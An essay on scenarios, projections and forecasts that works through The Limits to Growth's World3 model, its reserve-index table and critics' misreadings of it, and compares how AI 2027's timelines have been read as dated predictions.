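# When Risk Scenarios Are Read as Dated Predictions: The Limits to Growth and AI 2027

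## Scenarios, forecasts and the dates attached to them

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, is a short book that uses a computer model to examine how long population and industry can keep growing on a finite planet. The book describes the model's graphs as "not exact predictions of the values of the variables" in any particular year, but many people remember it for predicting a collapse, or the exhaustion of oil and metals, that never came.

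*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. Early in 2026, news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date later, and TechCentral.ie called the date a "deadline" in its headline, *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected 2027 again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

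Both works came from small teams writing for a wide audience. Four members of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology group led by Dennis Meadows wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy industrialists, scientists and officials. They wrote for general readers and left the equations to a separate technical report. AI 2027 was the first major release of a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The AI Futures Project says it hopes to help policymakers, AI companies, safety researchers and the general public, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario. Few of these readers would have had reason to know how forecasters use words like "scenario" and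 "projection".

### The terms

Suppose an engineer finds cracks in the steel of a road bridge. She tells the town council that if heavy lorries keep using it, the cracks will spread and the bridge will have to close. Her warning is a scenario, a description of what would follow if stated assumptions held. The assumption about the lorries is its condition. If she feeds traffic counts and crack measurements into a program, and it returns a crack length for each of the next twenty years, those figures are a projection, the numerical path that a model produces from a given set of assumptions. "The bridge will close in 2031" would be a point forecast, a single date with no range or probability.

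Climate researchers have had to be careful about these distinctions, because future temperatures depend on how much fuel people decide to burn. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their work, has defined the terms several times. IPCC (2007) defines scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods of how the future might unfold". The word is used more loosely in other fields, where a scenario may come with or without a probability. IPCC (2018) stresses that projections rest on assumptions that may or may not come true. According to the IPCC glossary *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". The engineer's projection would therefore become a forecast if she added that she expects the lorries to keep coming, even if her numbers stayed the same.

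Nor does she have to settle on a single year. Suppose that, with the lorries still running, she gives the following chances.

| Year after the inspection | Chance that the bridge closes in that year | Chance that it has closed by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 16% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 56% |
| 5 | 9% | 65% |
| Later, or never | 35% | |

This is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. The modal year, the most likely one, is year 2. The median year, by which the bridge is as likely as not to have closed, is year 4. They differ because the bridge cannot close before the inspection but might last for decades after it, so the probability is concentrated in the early years and then gradually declines. If the bridge were still open at the end of year 2, a councillor who had heard only "most likely in year 2" would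 probably conclude that the engineer had been wrong, even though the engineer had given that outcome a 72% chance.

AI forecasters call a forecast of when some capability will arrive a timeline, and their timelines tend to be lopsided, with the most likely year earlier than the median. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' modal year was 2027, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched the scenario, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly one chance in five that events would move at least that quickly. The year in the title doesn't show these differences. Even Lifland, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), said of the team's attempt to give the most likely timeline that "we could debate about whether that means the median or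 the mode".

Every figure in the table also assumes, without saying so, that the lorries keep crossing. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the council will ban them at once, and that a ban would save the bridge, then every chance of closure halves. The chance of closure within five years falls from 65% to about 33%. Unless she is certain that continued lorry traffic would eventually close the bridge, the chance that it ever closes is now below 50%, so there is no median year. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the steel and still publish very different dates, if one assumes the lorries keep crossing and the other allows for a ban. Lifland and colleagues stated their condition in their November 2026 forecast. They thought AI systems that could replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

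### What counts against an if-then claim

The engineer's scenario has the form "if A, then B", where A is lorries using the bridge and B is its closure. If the council bans lorries, her claim is untested whether the bridge stays open or a flood closes it, although a careless reader might give her credit if it floods. Events bear directly on the claim only when A holds, and they count against it if B does not follow.

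If a scenario's condition never occurs, events can neither refute nor confirm it. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, but this is a weak defence of a scenario, because the same rule makes "if the lorries keep crossing, the river will run backwards" true once the lorries have stopped. To judge whether the engineer was right, readers have to look at her measurements and reasoning.

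"In trouble" is more accurate than "refuted" because most serious scenarios present B only as probable, and only within some period. Suppose she had said that with the lorries running there was a 90% chance of closure within ten years, while a second engineer had said 30%. If the lorries keep running and the bridge is still open after ten years, she had given that outcome a 10% chance and the second engineer had given it 70%. The result therefore favours the second engineer's forecast by seven to one, which is strong evidence but not proof. An open bridge after only four years would be much weaker evidence, and how weak would depend on how she had spread the 90% over the ten years.

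In the first conclusion of the 1972 book, Meadows and colleagues wrote that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth "sometime within the next one hundred years", and the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. That period runs to 2072, so the absence of a collapse by 2000 could not show whether the conclusion was right, whether or not the trends had continued.

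### When the author also thinks the condition likely

Now let the engineer add that the council is slow and that there is an 80% chance it will leave the lorries alone. Combined with her 90% chance of closure if it does, this gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

She has now told the town that the bridge will probably close, so her scenario includes a forecast. That forecast can fail because the council bans lorries or because the steel holds even though they keep crossing. Suppose a ban would certainly save the bridge. Out of a hundred towns like this one, she expects 28 to have an open bridge after ten years: 20 because the council banned lorries, and 8 because the lorries kept crossing and the steel held. By her own figures, an open bridge is more likely to mean that she misjudged the council than that she misjudged the steel. Anyone can check which it was by watching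 whether lorries still cross. But she can no longer say that she was only describing what would happen if the lorries stayed, because she also said that they probably would.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) contains both conditional and unconditional claims about the future. Its phrase "most probable result" describes what would follow if society did not change course, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction of what will happen. Meadows and colleagues leaned towards expecting change. They held that collapse was bound to come only if "our present way of doing things will not change", and they mentioned "many likely changes in the system". Towards the end, though, they wrote that they suspected growth could not continue for another hundred years. They attached no condition to that sentence, so it is a forecast, if a cautious one, and their disclaimers about exact values and dates do not cover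 it.

AI 2027 is much more plainly a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess" and wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy", though they also described it as one of many possible futures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had worked hard to fill it with "concrete, falsifiable predictions". By the IPCC's rule, this makes it a forecast. Saying "it was only a scenario" is therefore a poor defence of AI 2027, though it fairly answers many complaints about the 1972 book.

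A long, specific scenario is almost sure to be wrong somewhere. Ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, have only about an 11% chance of all being right. In the AXRP interview, Lifland agreed that many of the very concrete events were individually unlikely, but said that on the most important points the authors had tried to write down what they thought most probable. It seems reasonable to hold them to those points and be more forgiving about the rest.

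### Four meanings of "the prediction failed"

Five years after the inspection, the bridge is open, and the local newspaper reports that the engineer's prediction failed. That claim could mean four things, and each needs different evidence.

The engineer may have been wrong only about the date. Lorries still cross the bridge, but the cracks are spreading as she described, only more slowly, and it will close in year 9 instead of year 5. Meadows and colleagues used the example of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone knows that it will come down, but predicting exactly when and where requires knowing the wind, the altitude and the force of the throw. They claimed the first kind of knowledge about the world economy and said they lacked the second. Similarly, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports changed dates but keeps the view that AI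 beyond human ability will eventually arrive and might arrive soon. Timing still matters, though. Four extra years may be enough to build a new bridge, and an engineer who keeps postponing the closure will eventually have to admit that her account of the steel is wrong.

Another possibility is that the assumptions did not hold because the council read the engineer's report and banned the lorries. In that case the bridge is open because of her warning, which is the result she wanted. The Club of Rome's commentary at the end of the 1972 book says the whole project had this purpose, to warn of crises so that people could make changes "to ensure that these crises do not take place". Someone who sees only that the bridge is open cannot tell a warning that worked from a false alarm. The traffic records will show whether the lorries stopped, but not why. If a new motorway had drawn them away, the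 engineer would deserve no credit.

The model may instead have been wrong. Suppose the lorries kept coming and the steel held because cracks in that kind of steel grow at a third of the rate her program assumed. This is an error about causes, and it can be found before the closure date. Her projection gave a crack length for every year, so someone can measure the cracks after two or three years and compare them with her figures. The comparison is a fair test of the model only if traffic has stayed close to what she assumed. Otherwise, any difference may partly reflect the change in traffic.

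The last possibility is that there was no danger, and no amount of lorry traffic would have brought the bridge down. People often mean this when they say a prediction failed, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. A wrong date or a ban on lorries does not prove it. Nor does a bad model, because the river may be washing away the foundations, which the engineer never examined. To show that the bridge is safe, someone would have to test it under load or find from the original drawings how much spare strength the builders allowed.

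## How the World3 model produced its scenarios in 1972

The graphs in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) came from a computer model called World3. Dennis Meadows's team developed it from a prototype designed by Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model had five sectors: population, industrial capital (factories, machines and vehicles), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The team gave each sector its 1900 value and had a computer calculate how the sectors would affect one another up to 2100.

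Meadows and colleagues deliberately kept World3 simple. It treats the world as one average population, with no separate countries. A single pollutant stands for long-lived substances such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides, and a single resource stands for every mineral and fuel. About a hundred causal links connect the sectors, and the evidence behind them varies a great deal. The team could compare steel consumption across many countries to estimate the link between income and resource use. They had very little worldwide data on how pollution affects length of life, so they tried several curves and found that the choice made little difference to the general shape of the results. They settled on a curve in which pollution at ten times its level at the time does almost no harm and pollution at a hundred times that level does a great deal.

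### Loops and delays

Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. More people have more babies, who grow up and have babies of their own. More factories make more machines, and some of those machines equip new factories. Both loops compound like interest in a savings account. A balancing loop works against each one, since more people die each year in a larger population and more machines wear out in a larger stock. Around 1970, the reinforcing loops were much stronger. World population was growing by 2.1% a year, which would double it in 33 years, and industrial output by about 7%, which would double it in ten.

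At first this growth helps people eat more and live longer, because industry supplies tractors, fertiliser, clinics and schools. Richer families also want fewer children, though the team assumed this change would take a generation or two. But industry also uses up resources and releases pollution, which shortens lives and cuts harvests. With enough growth, food per person falls, deaths rise and new factories become harder to pay for.

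In World3 these pressures arrive late. If they arrived promptly, population and industry might level off gently. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having only two children. Some pollutants take up to 20 years to cause cancer. In a separate simulation, two members of the team phased out the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

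A system that grows quickly while its warnings arrive late will pass a limit before anything slows it down. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded while a passenger calls out directions, which is safe only at low speed. Going past the limit can also lower it, as when goats overgraze a hillside and the soil washes away. The team called the result overshoot and collapse, meaning growth past a sustainable level followed by a steep decline in population and output.

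### How the resource sector stops growth

Demand for World3's single resource depends on the size of the population and how rich people are. In 1970 the average American used about seven times as much as the average person worldwide. The team assumed that other countries would follow the American path as they grew richer, with use per person rising steeply and then levelling off. In the model, about 95% of the 1900 stock is still in the ground in 1970, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry never uses all of it, because extraction becomes too expensive first.

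*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) describes the model's rule for how much industrial capital goes to extracting resources, which the team published in a technical report in 1974. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the resource is gone. The team kept the share flat up to that point because they expected better technology to make up for poorer ores. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resource is left. The team based the curve on data about resources that were becoming scarce, such as the cost of exploring for oil in the United States.

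Capital used to extract resources cannot make anything else. For illustration, suppose the world has 100 units of industrial capital and 5 of them wear out each year. Each unit not used for extraction produces a third of a unit of goods a year, and a fifth of those goods are new capital.

| Share of capital in extraction | Goods produced | New capital | Capital worn out | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
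| 5% | 31.7 | 6.3 | 5 | +1.3 |
| 25% | 25.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 2.7 | 5 | −2.3 |

In this example, growth stops when extraction takes a quarter of all capital. Under World3's rule, more than a quarter of the resource is still in the ground at that point. The reinforcing loop then shrinks capital instead of growing it, because less capital makes fewer goods, which leaves even less new capital the following year. Farms and hospitals in World3 depend on industrial goods, so food and health care decline as well.

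### The four runs

For the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that the relationships of 1900 to 1970 would continue unchanged. Population, food and industrial output keep growing into the early twenty-first century. Then the cost of extraction leaves too little for investment, as in the example above, and industry collapses. Population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, until shortages of food and medical care push up the death rate. Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs and deliberately made the time axis vague. Turner places the collapse at about the middle of the twenty-first century.

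The team then doubled the 1900 stock of resources, in case they had underestimated it, and changed nothing else. Industry grows larger than in the standard run and produces more pollution than the environment can absorb. Deaths rise abruptly, food production falls, and industry still uses up most of the extra resources by the end of the run. *The Limits to Growth* gives no date for this collapse, but it says that even the most optimistic assumptions about technology never postponed collapse beyond 2100.

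In World3, doubling the supply of oil and metal was not enough to prevent a collapse. This result is less secure than the standard run's because it depends on the pollution sector, where Meadows and colleagues admitted that knowledge had its "most glaring deficiencies".

The run that Turner calls "comprehensive technology" ended a series of attempts to remove one limit after another. Meadows and colleagues kept the doubled resource stock and assumed that from 1975 recycling would cut the need for newly mined resources to a quarter. Pollution still stopped growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, farmland ran out. They then doubled crop yields, but industry was soon making four times as many goods, which cancelled the cut in pollution. At the 7% growth rate of the 1960s, output would quadruple in about 20 years.

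The full run adds perfect, voluntary birth control. For a time, population is constant and average world income comes close to the American level of 1970. Then soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together end growth. Turner dates this collapse to the latter part of the twenty-first century, so the technology in this run delays the collapse by some decades.

In the "stabilized world" run, people's wishes change too. From 1975, couples want two children on average and have perfect birth control. Industrial output per person stays at about its 1975 level, and spare capacity goes into consumer goods instead of new factories. Meadows and colleagues kept the cuts in resource use and pollution, moved spending from factory goods towards services, made food and soil a priority, and made machines last longer. Because of the delays, population still grows well beyond its 1975 level before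 levelling off. People remain better off than the 1970 world average, and there is no collapse before the run ends in 2100.

The Limits to Growth did not suppose that the world could or should adopt such policies suddenly in 1975. It also reported a run in which the policies began in 2000, and food and resource shortages returned before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used about as much of the resource as the stabilized world used in 125 years.

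### The reserve indices

Turner notes that critics have often falsely claimed that The Limits to Growth predicted that resources would run out by the end of the twentieth century. Its table of nineteen metals and fuels does give very short lifetimes for some of them, but these come from a short formula and not from World3.

For each resource, Meadows and colleagues divided known reserves by current annual use to get the static reserve index, the number of years the reserves would last if use never changed. They then calculated an exponential reserve index, which assumes that use keeps growing at a constant rate.

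The formula is easy to derive. Call current annual use U and its growth rate r. After t years annual use has grown to U × e^(rt), and the total used so far is

U × (e^(rt) − 1) / r.

The reserves run out when this total equals the reserves. Dividing both by U turns the reserves into the static index, s, so

(e^(rt) − 1) / r = s,

and solving for t gives

t = ln(rs + 1) / r.

Known reserves of chromium were about 775 million tonnes, and miners were extracting about 1.85 million tonnes a year, so s is roughly 420 years. Use was growing by 2.6% a year, so rs + 1 is 0.026 × 420 + 1 = 11.92. The natural logarithm of 11.92 is 2.478, and dividing by 0.026 gives about 95 years. To see how new discoveries might change the result, *The Limits to Growth* repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, replacing s with 5s.

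| Resource | Static index (s) | Growth of use (r) | Years, known reserves | Years, five times known reserves | Figures in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95.3 | 154.5 | 95 and 154 |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9.1 | 28.8 | 9 and 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20.3 | 50.1 | 20 and 50 |

The book's arithmetic is therefore sound. Growth in use cuts the time chromium reserves last from 420 years to 95, but makes little difference to gold, because eleven years is too short for use to grow much. Growth also reduces the benefit of extra reserves. Five times as much chromium would last another 1,680 years at constant use, but only another 59 with growing use. Each doubling of the reserves adds at most the time it takes for use to double, which is about 27 years for chromium.

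Counted from 1970, the indices for known reserves give exhaustion dates of 1979 for gold and 1990 for petroleum. Those dates would hold only if nobody added to the reserves and use kept growing at the same rate until they ran out. Turner explains that reserves include only what people have discovered, or soon expect to, and can extract economically with current methods, so estimates generally rise over time. Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors.

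*The Limits to Growth* gives an example from a separate model by William Behrens, one of the book's four authors. In his model, the price of chromium rises as the good ores run out, and buyers economise or switch to other metals. A resource like chromium then lasts 125 years, 30 years longer than its exponential index, and doubling the reserves extends this to 145 years.

*The Limits to Growth* was not always carefully worded. It described the exponential index as "the probable lifetime of each resource" if growth in use continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current rate of growth. A reader who missed these conditions could easily have taken the table for a list of expected dates.

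The same formula helps explain why doubling World3's resources gained so little time. If resource use grew by 4% a year from 1970, half of the original stock would be gone by about 2014 and three-quarters by about 2023, so the share of capital used for extraction would jump from 5% to 60% in about nine years. The rise is slower in World3 itself, because resource use slows when industry does. Doubling the 1900 stock would delay the halfway point only to about 2030. Turner reports that at about this growth rate, even large errors in the assumed cost of extraction made little difference to when costs began to rise.

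### Illustrations, conditions, disclaimers and predictions

Some of the book's figures only illustrate what steady growth would lead to. Examples are the reserve indices and a table that extends the growth of income per person in ten countries to the year 2000. Meadows and colleagues wrote that the table's values were "not predictions" and would almost certainly not come true.

Many other statements have the if-then form. The one with the earliest date concerns farmland. *The Limits to Growth* projected "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed to feed each person stayed as they were. Better yields would reduce the land each person needed, so the condition could easily fail. Each doubling of yields, by the book's calculation, would delay the shortage by about 30 years. The book also projected that most of the important nonrenewable resources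 would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially. High prices in 2072 would confirm this even if no resource had run out.

The Limits to Growth repeatedly and clearly warns against reading its scenarios as predictions. Meadows and colleagues wrote that the exact timing of events in the standard run "is not meaningful", and, after the technology runs, that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They also thought the model valid only up to the point in each graph where growth ends and collapse begins, since people would surely change their behaviour once incomes and population started to fall. Readers who treat the decline in the standard run as a forecast are therefore relying on the part that Meadows and colleagues trusted least.

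*The Limits to Growth* expressed much more confidence that growth would end. It called a sudden decline the "most probable result" of unchanged trends, and said of the standard run, "with some confidence", that without major change in the present system growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Even with that condition, "certainly" is a strong word for a result from a model the book had called imperfect and unfinished. The book defended the claim by saying that the model used optimistic estimates wherever there was doubt and left out wars and epidemics, so growth would probably end sooner in reality than in the model.

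After the technology runs, Meadows and colleagues wrote in italics that the "basic behavior mode of the world system" is exponential growth followed by collapse. This sentence is especially easy to misquote because, on its own, it sounds like an unconditional prediction about the real world. The sentence before it limits the conclusion to the assumptions they had tested so far, and the next chapter presents the stabilized runs, which avoid collapse.

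*The Limits to Growth* also contains at least one ordinary numerical forecast. It says the world could expect "around 7 billion persons in 30 more years" unless death rates rose sharply. It says people would strive to prevent such a rise, and later refers to the 7 billion people of the year 2000 without any condition. This figure came from birth rates and the number of future parents already alive, so the book's disclaimers about World3's graphs do not apply to it.

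## How the book came to be credited with failed predictions

By the 1990s, many people wrongly believed that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted that oil and several metals would run out by about 1992, and that society would collapse by 2000 or sooner. The belief about oil and metals grew out of real figures in the book's table of reserves, but the belief about collapse has no such basis, since industry in the standard run is still growing in 2000.

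### The first misreading

Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), three economists who reviewed the book in the *New York Times* that April, called it "an empty and misleading work". They objected mainly to the model's assumptions about technology, but they also misreported the standard run, writing that world reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials "are exhausted within 40 years". World3 could not have produced that result because it combined all such materials into a single resource.

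The figures almost certainly came from the separate table of reserves. If nobody adds to the known reserves, the table gives silver and mercury 13 years each and tungsten 28. With five times the known reserves, it gives them 42, 41 and 72 years respectively, all longer than 40. The reviewers had apparently taken a calculation about known reserves and described it as an event in the model.

They also wrote that simulations with the model "invariably end in collapse", but the stabilized runs do not. They may have meant only the runs in which growth continues, since they had just reported the book's view that halting growth would avoid a collapse. Turner thinks both statements spread widely.

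### How known reserves became all the oil in the world

When the book came out in 1972, none of its dates had passed, so nobody could say that a prediction had failed. In *Cassandra's curse* (2011), Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who defends the book, argues that later changes in the oil market made people readier to believe that one had. The oil crises of the 1970s seemed to confirm the book's warning, but in the 1980s new oil from the North Sea and Saudi Arabia brought prices down. People who had thought the crisis was the predicted catastrophe then concluded that the book had been refuted. The timing fits this explanation, though Bardi has no survey to support it.

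In October 1989 Ronald Bailey, the science editor of *Forbes*, attacked the book and Jay Forrester in an article called "Dr. Doom". As Bardi quotes him, Bailey said the book had "predicted that at 1972 rates of growth the world would run out of" eight materials, and he gave a year for each. The table below compares his years with the book's figures.

| Resource | Index for known reserves (years) | Year given in *Forbes* | Index for five times known reserves (years) | Year this would give, counting from 1972 |
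|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9 | 1981 | 29 | 2001 |
| Mercury | 13 | 1985 | 41 | 2013 |
| Tin | 15 | 1987 | 61 | 2033 |
| Zinc | 18 | 1990 | 50 | 2022 |
| Petroleum | 20 | 1992 | 50 | 2022 |
| Copper | 21 | 1993 | 48 | 2020 |
| Lead | 21 | 1993 | 64 | 2036 |
| Natural gas | 22 | 1993 | 49 | 2021 |

Bailey's years equal 1972 plus the index for known reserves, except for natural gas, which is off by one year. He kept the index's condition about growth in use, but where the book had "known reserves", he wrote that "the world" would run out. This turned a calculation about the oil that companies had already found into a prediction about all the oil there is.

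The journalist Gregg Easterbrook also dropped the condition about growth. In the preface to *A Moment on the Earth* (1995), he wrote that *The Limits to Growth* "projected that petroleum would be exhausted by the 1990s".

Bailey's list also left out the column for five times the known reserves. Turner makes the same complaint about *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), by the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg. The omission was misleading, but it matters less than Turner suggests, because six of the eight years in that column have also passed without the world running out of any of those six materials. Including the column would only have postponed the supposed failure, so the better answer to Bailey is that neither column was a forecast.

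Lomborg later used the omitted column, but selectively. *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* (Lomborg 2012) lists twelve materials that the book supposedly expected to run out before 2012. The list is correct only for known reserves. With five times those reserves, and counting from 1970 as Lomborg does, only gold and mercury would have run out by then. These are the only two materials for which he quotes the fivefold figures in that passage. He also treats the fivefold figure, which was only a supposition, as an upper limit, writing that the authors had predicted gold "would certainly" run out by 1999.

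### How the claims spread

When several of the original authors published an update, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992, critics looked back at the 1972 book. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Pyne wrote that it had "predicted a much more dire situation than actually came to be". Reuters noted that China and India had not been "reduced to wholesale starvation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went furthest, claiming that the original study had expected modern society "to perish by the 1980s" if business continued as usual.

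The mistake also reached an academic journal. In comments on a paper by the economist William Nordhaus, Robert Stavins of Harvard wrote that, according to the book, gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should by then have been "thoroughly exhausted". Bardi says Stavins took this directly from *Forbes*. That is doubtful, because Stavins included silver, which is not in the passage Bardi quotes from Bailey, and wrote that natural gas would last at most eight more years by the book's account.

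Small differences in the dates suggest that critics did not all copy one article. A law-journal review of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* has gold running out by 1979, petroleum by 1990 and natural gas by 1992, which matches the table if one counts from 1970. An article reposted to a mailing list and archived at ibiblio (2002) counts from 1972 and has gold running out in 1981 and zinc in 1990. At least two people probably consulted the table themselves and read it as a list of dates. The book's phrase "probable lifetime" must have made that easier.

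The law-journal reviewer also quoted the book as saying that there would be "a desperate [arable] land shortage before the year 2000", but left out the condition that population growth and land needs remained unchanged.

People who admired the book also misreported it. In "Integrating Environment and Development", a chapter of its 2002 *Global Environment Outlook*, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) wrote that the book's main conclusion was that the global system would overshoot and collapse "by the year 2000" if trends continued. UNEP kept the condition but shortened the book's time frame from a hundred years to 28. It had no obvious wish to discredit the authors, since the same passage credits them with making the idea of "outer limits" widely known.

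Turner found false claims of this kind in peer-reviewed journals, books, newspapers, magazines and websites, as well as in a talk at the Royal Society of Arts in London, teaching material for children and a text for economics students. One book on sustainable development said that models of this type showed most life on Earth dying out by about 2195, although the World3 runs stop in 2100 and none shows human extinction. Turner relied on an unpublished survey and gives examples instead of a count, so his list shows how widely the claims spread but not what share of writers got the book wrong.

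The claims kept changing after that. Bailey (2004), in evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives, restored the word "known" but gave six materials the same date, 1992. He also described the growth rates as ones the authors "expected to occur", which turned the remaining condition into a forecast. Lomborg dated the predicted collapse to just after 2010, so he conceded in 2012 that it might be too soon to call it "definitively falsified". The Wilson Quarterly's *Revisiting an alarmist classic* (2012) summarised his article without this concession and called the world "safely past its predicted expiration date".

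Some corrections were wrong as well. The US Bureau of Mines supplied the reserves and growth rates, but the notes to the table show that Meadows and colleagues calculated the exponential index themselves. Turner nevertheless says the book clearly attributes the 40-year claim in the *New York Times* review to the Bureau. An article in The Conversation, replying to a list of vanishing commodities in *The Australian*, then cited Turner to argue that the depletion figures were a statement by the Bureau and not the work of Meadows and colleagues.

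### Donella Meadows's reply

Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, answered her critics in a 1995 newspaper column, available on her institute's website (Meadows, 2012). She quoted Easterbrook and the claims of 1992 and wrote, "Whatever book these people are talking about, it's not the one we wrote." She said the book "makes no absolute predictions", only "if, then" statements, some of them very optimistic.

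She thought people repeated the story because they wanted it to be true. She pointed out that nobody had ever criticised the optimistic scenarios for being too cheerful. Wishful thinking may explain some of the attacks, but not UNEP's mistake. A simpler explanation for that mistake is that people remember a collapse better than the assumptions behind it. Bardi wonders whether industry organised a campaign, as chemical manufacturers had discussed doing against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but admits he has no evidence of one.

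Meadows had met Easterbrook at a conference a few years before his book came out. She told him that she disliked being infamous for something she had never said, and asked what she could do about it. He replied that she couldn't do much, because journalists used a computer database to look up everything in print about a book or a person. Each time someone repeated a rumour, the database gained another entry, so the rumour "strengthens itself". He said she could only wait for someone to repeat it, then write a correction and get that into the database. Easterbrook later repeated the rumour himself, and Meadows wrote her column to correct it.

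His remark explains the error's persistence better than its origin. A reporter who finds twenty articles that agree will naturally treat them as twenty confirmations, even if nineteen of the writers copied the twentieth. A single correction does little to change that impression, and in 2008 Turner could name only a few publications that had pointed out the mistake.

### Was it "only a scenario"?

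Meadows was right about the claims she quoted. The book did not say that oil would be gone by the 1990s, that China and India would starve by then, or that society would perish by the 1980s.

Lomborg rejects the defence as "sophistry", arguing that the way the authors presented the book, and the way readers understood it, made it "obvious" that it contained clear predictions. How readers understood a book is weak evidence of what its authors claimed, especially when so many of those readers were repeating each other. The text contradicts him on oil and metals, as the book's separate model of chromium shows, but his point about presentation is stronger.

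In her column, Meadows denied only that the book made "absolute" predictions. The book says in several places what is likely, and its first conclusion gives a "most probable result." Just before the standard run, the authors ask what the world's "most likely behavior mode" will be as it approaches its limits. They also say they do not expect later revisions to change their broad conclusions much. These are claims about the real world, even without exact dates.

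The forecast of 7 billion people in 2000 was wrong. In the late 1990s, the Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After ‘Limits to Growth,’ the Earth Betters the Experts* put the likely figure at barely 6 billion. World population was about 3.8 billion in 1972, so the forecast implied an increase of roughly 3.2 billion, but the actual increase was about 2.2 billion. This is a much better example of a failed prediction than oil or gold, but the critics quoted above did not use it. Passell, Roberts and Ross had made almost the same forecast, writing that population, if unchecked, was "likely to double by the year 2000".

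The book's authors had called exact timing meaningless, but graphs with years along the bottom conveyed this poorly. Even with a vague time axis, anyone could estimate a rough year from a falling curve. Passell, Roberts and Ross had income per person starting to fall around 2020. Lomborg put the collapse just after 2010, and Turner puts it at about mid-century. These dates differ partly because they refer to different events, such as the peak of a curve and the steep part of its decline.

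The publicity was less cautious than the text. The team presented its findings at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington with a member of the US Cabinet present, and the *New York Times* reported them on its front page. According to Passell, Roberts and Ross, press agents called the book a "rediscovery of the laws of nature". *Time* opened its story with cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and plague survivors growing food on the freeways of Los Angeles, and called this a "grim inevitability" unless society gave up its dedication to growth. The authors did not write that, but the launch was bound to reach far more people than would read the disclaimers. The Club of Rome, which sponsored the work, still summarizes it as a statement of likelihood, saying on its website that the earth "probably cannot support" present rates of growth much beyond 2100.

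At first, readers could not check the conditions for themselves. Meadows and colleagues argued that a formal model was better than intuition because every assumption was "open to inspection and criticism by all", but the technical report with the equations came out two years after the book. World3 has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and other fixed numbers. A conditional claim is hard to judge when most of its conditions are unpublished, and until the report appeared, most people had to accept or reject the graphs without seeing most of the assumptions behind them.

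Brian Hayes, a science writer who translated the whole model into another programming language, discusses the book's disclaimers in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). He argues that the book is still "full of blunt statements about the future". His example, the book's first conclusion, is a poor one because it begins with "If".

Hayes makes a better argument about policy when he writes that, whether or not the models were meant to predict, their makers offered them as "an explicit guide to public policy". In the 1970s Forrester recommended to a congressional committee that governments slow population growth by cutting investment in industry and food production. Advice like that depends on the model being right about what would happen with and without the policy. Similarly, an engineer who wants a council to ban lorries from a bridge can admit that she doesn't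 know the year in which it would otherwise close, but she still has to claim that her calculations apply to the bridge.

The disclaimers therefore answer complaints about exact dates and values, and complaints that leave out the conditions, but not criticism of the claim that continued growth would probably end in collapse. That claim was the reason *The Limits to Growth* recommended a different course. Hayes thinks such a painful proposal needs to meet a very high standard of evidence, and he regards World3 as "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

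Supporters have also treated the scenarios as predictions when the results looked good. Greer (2022) wrote that every variable "did exactly what the World3 model predicted it would". That is too strong even by Turner's figures, in which death rates fell below the model's. In 2012, Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* described World3 as a program that "predicts a collapse" and might be "on target". The article in The Conversation calls the scenarios "remarkably accurate" and then explains that the book "did not attempt to make accurate predictions".

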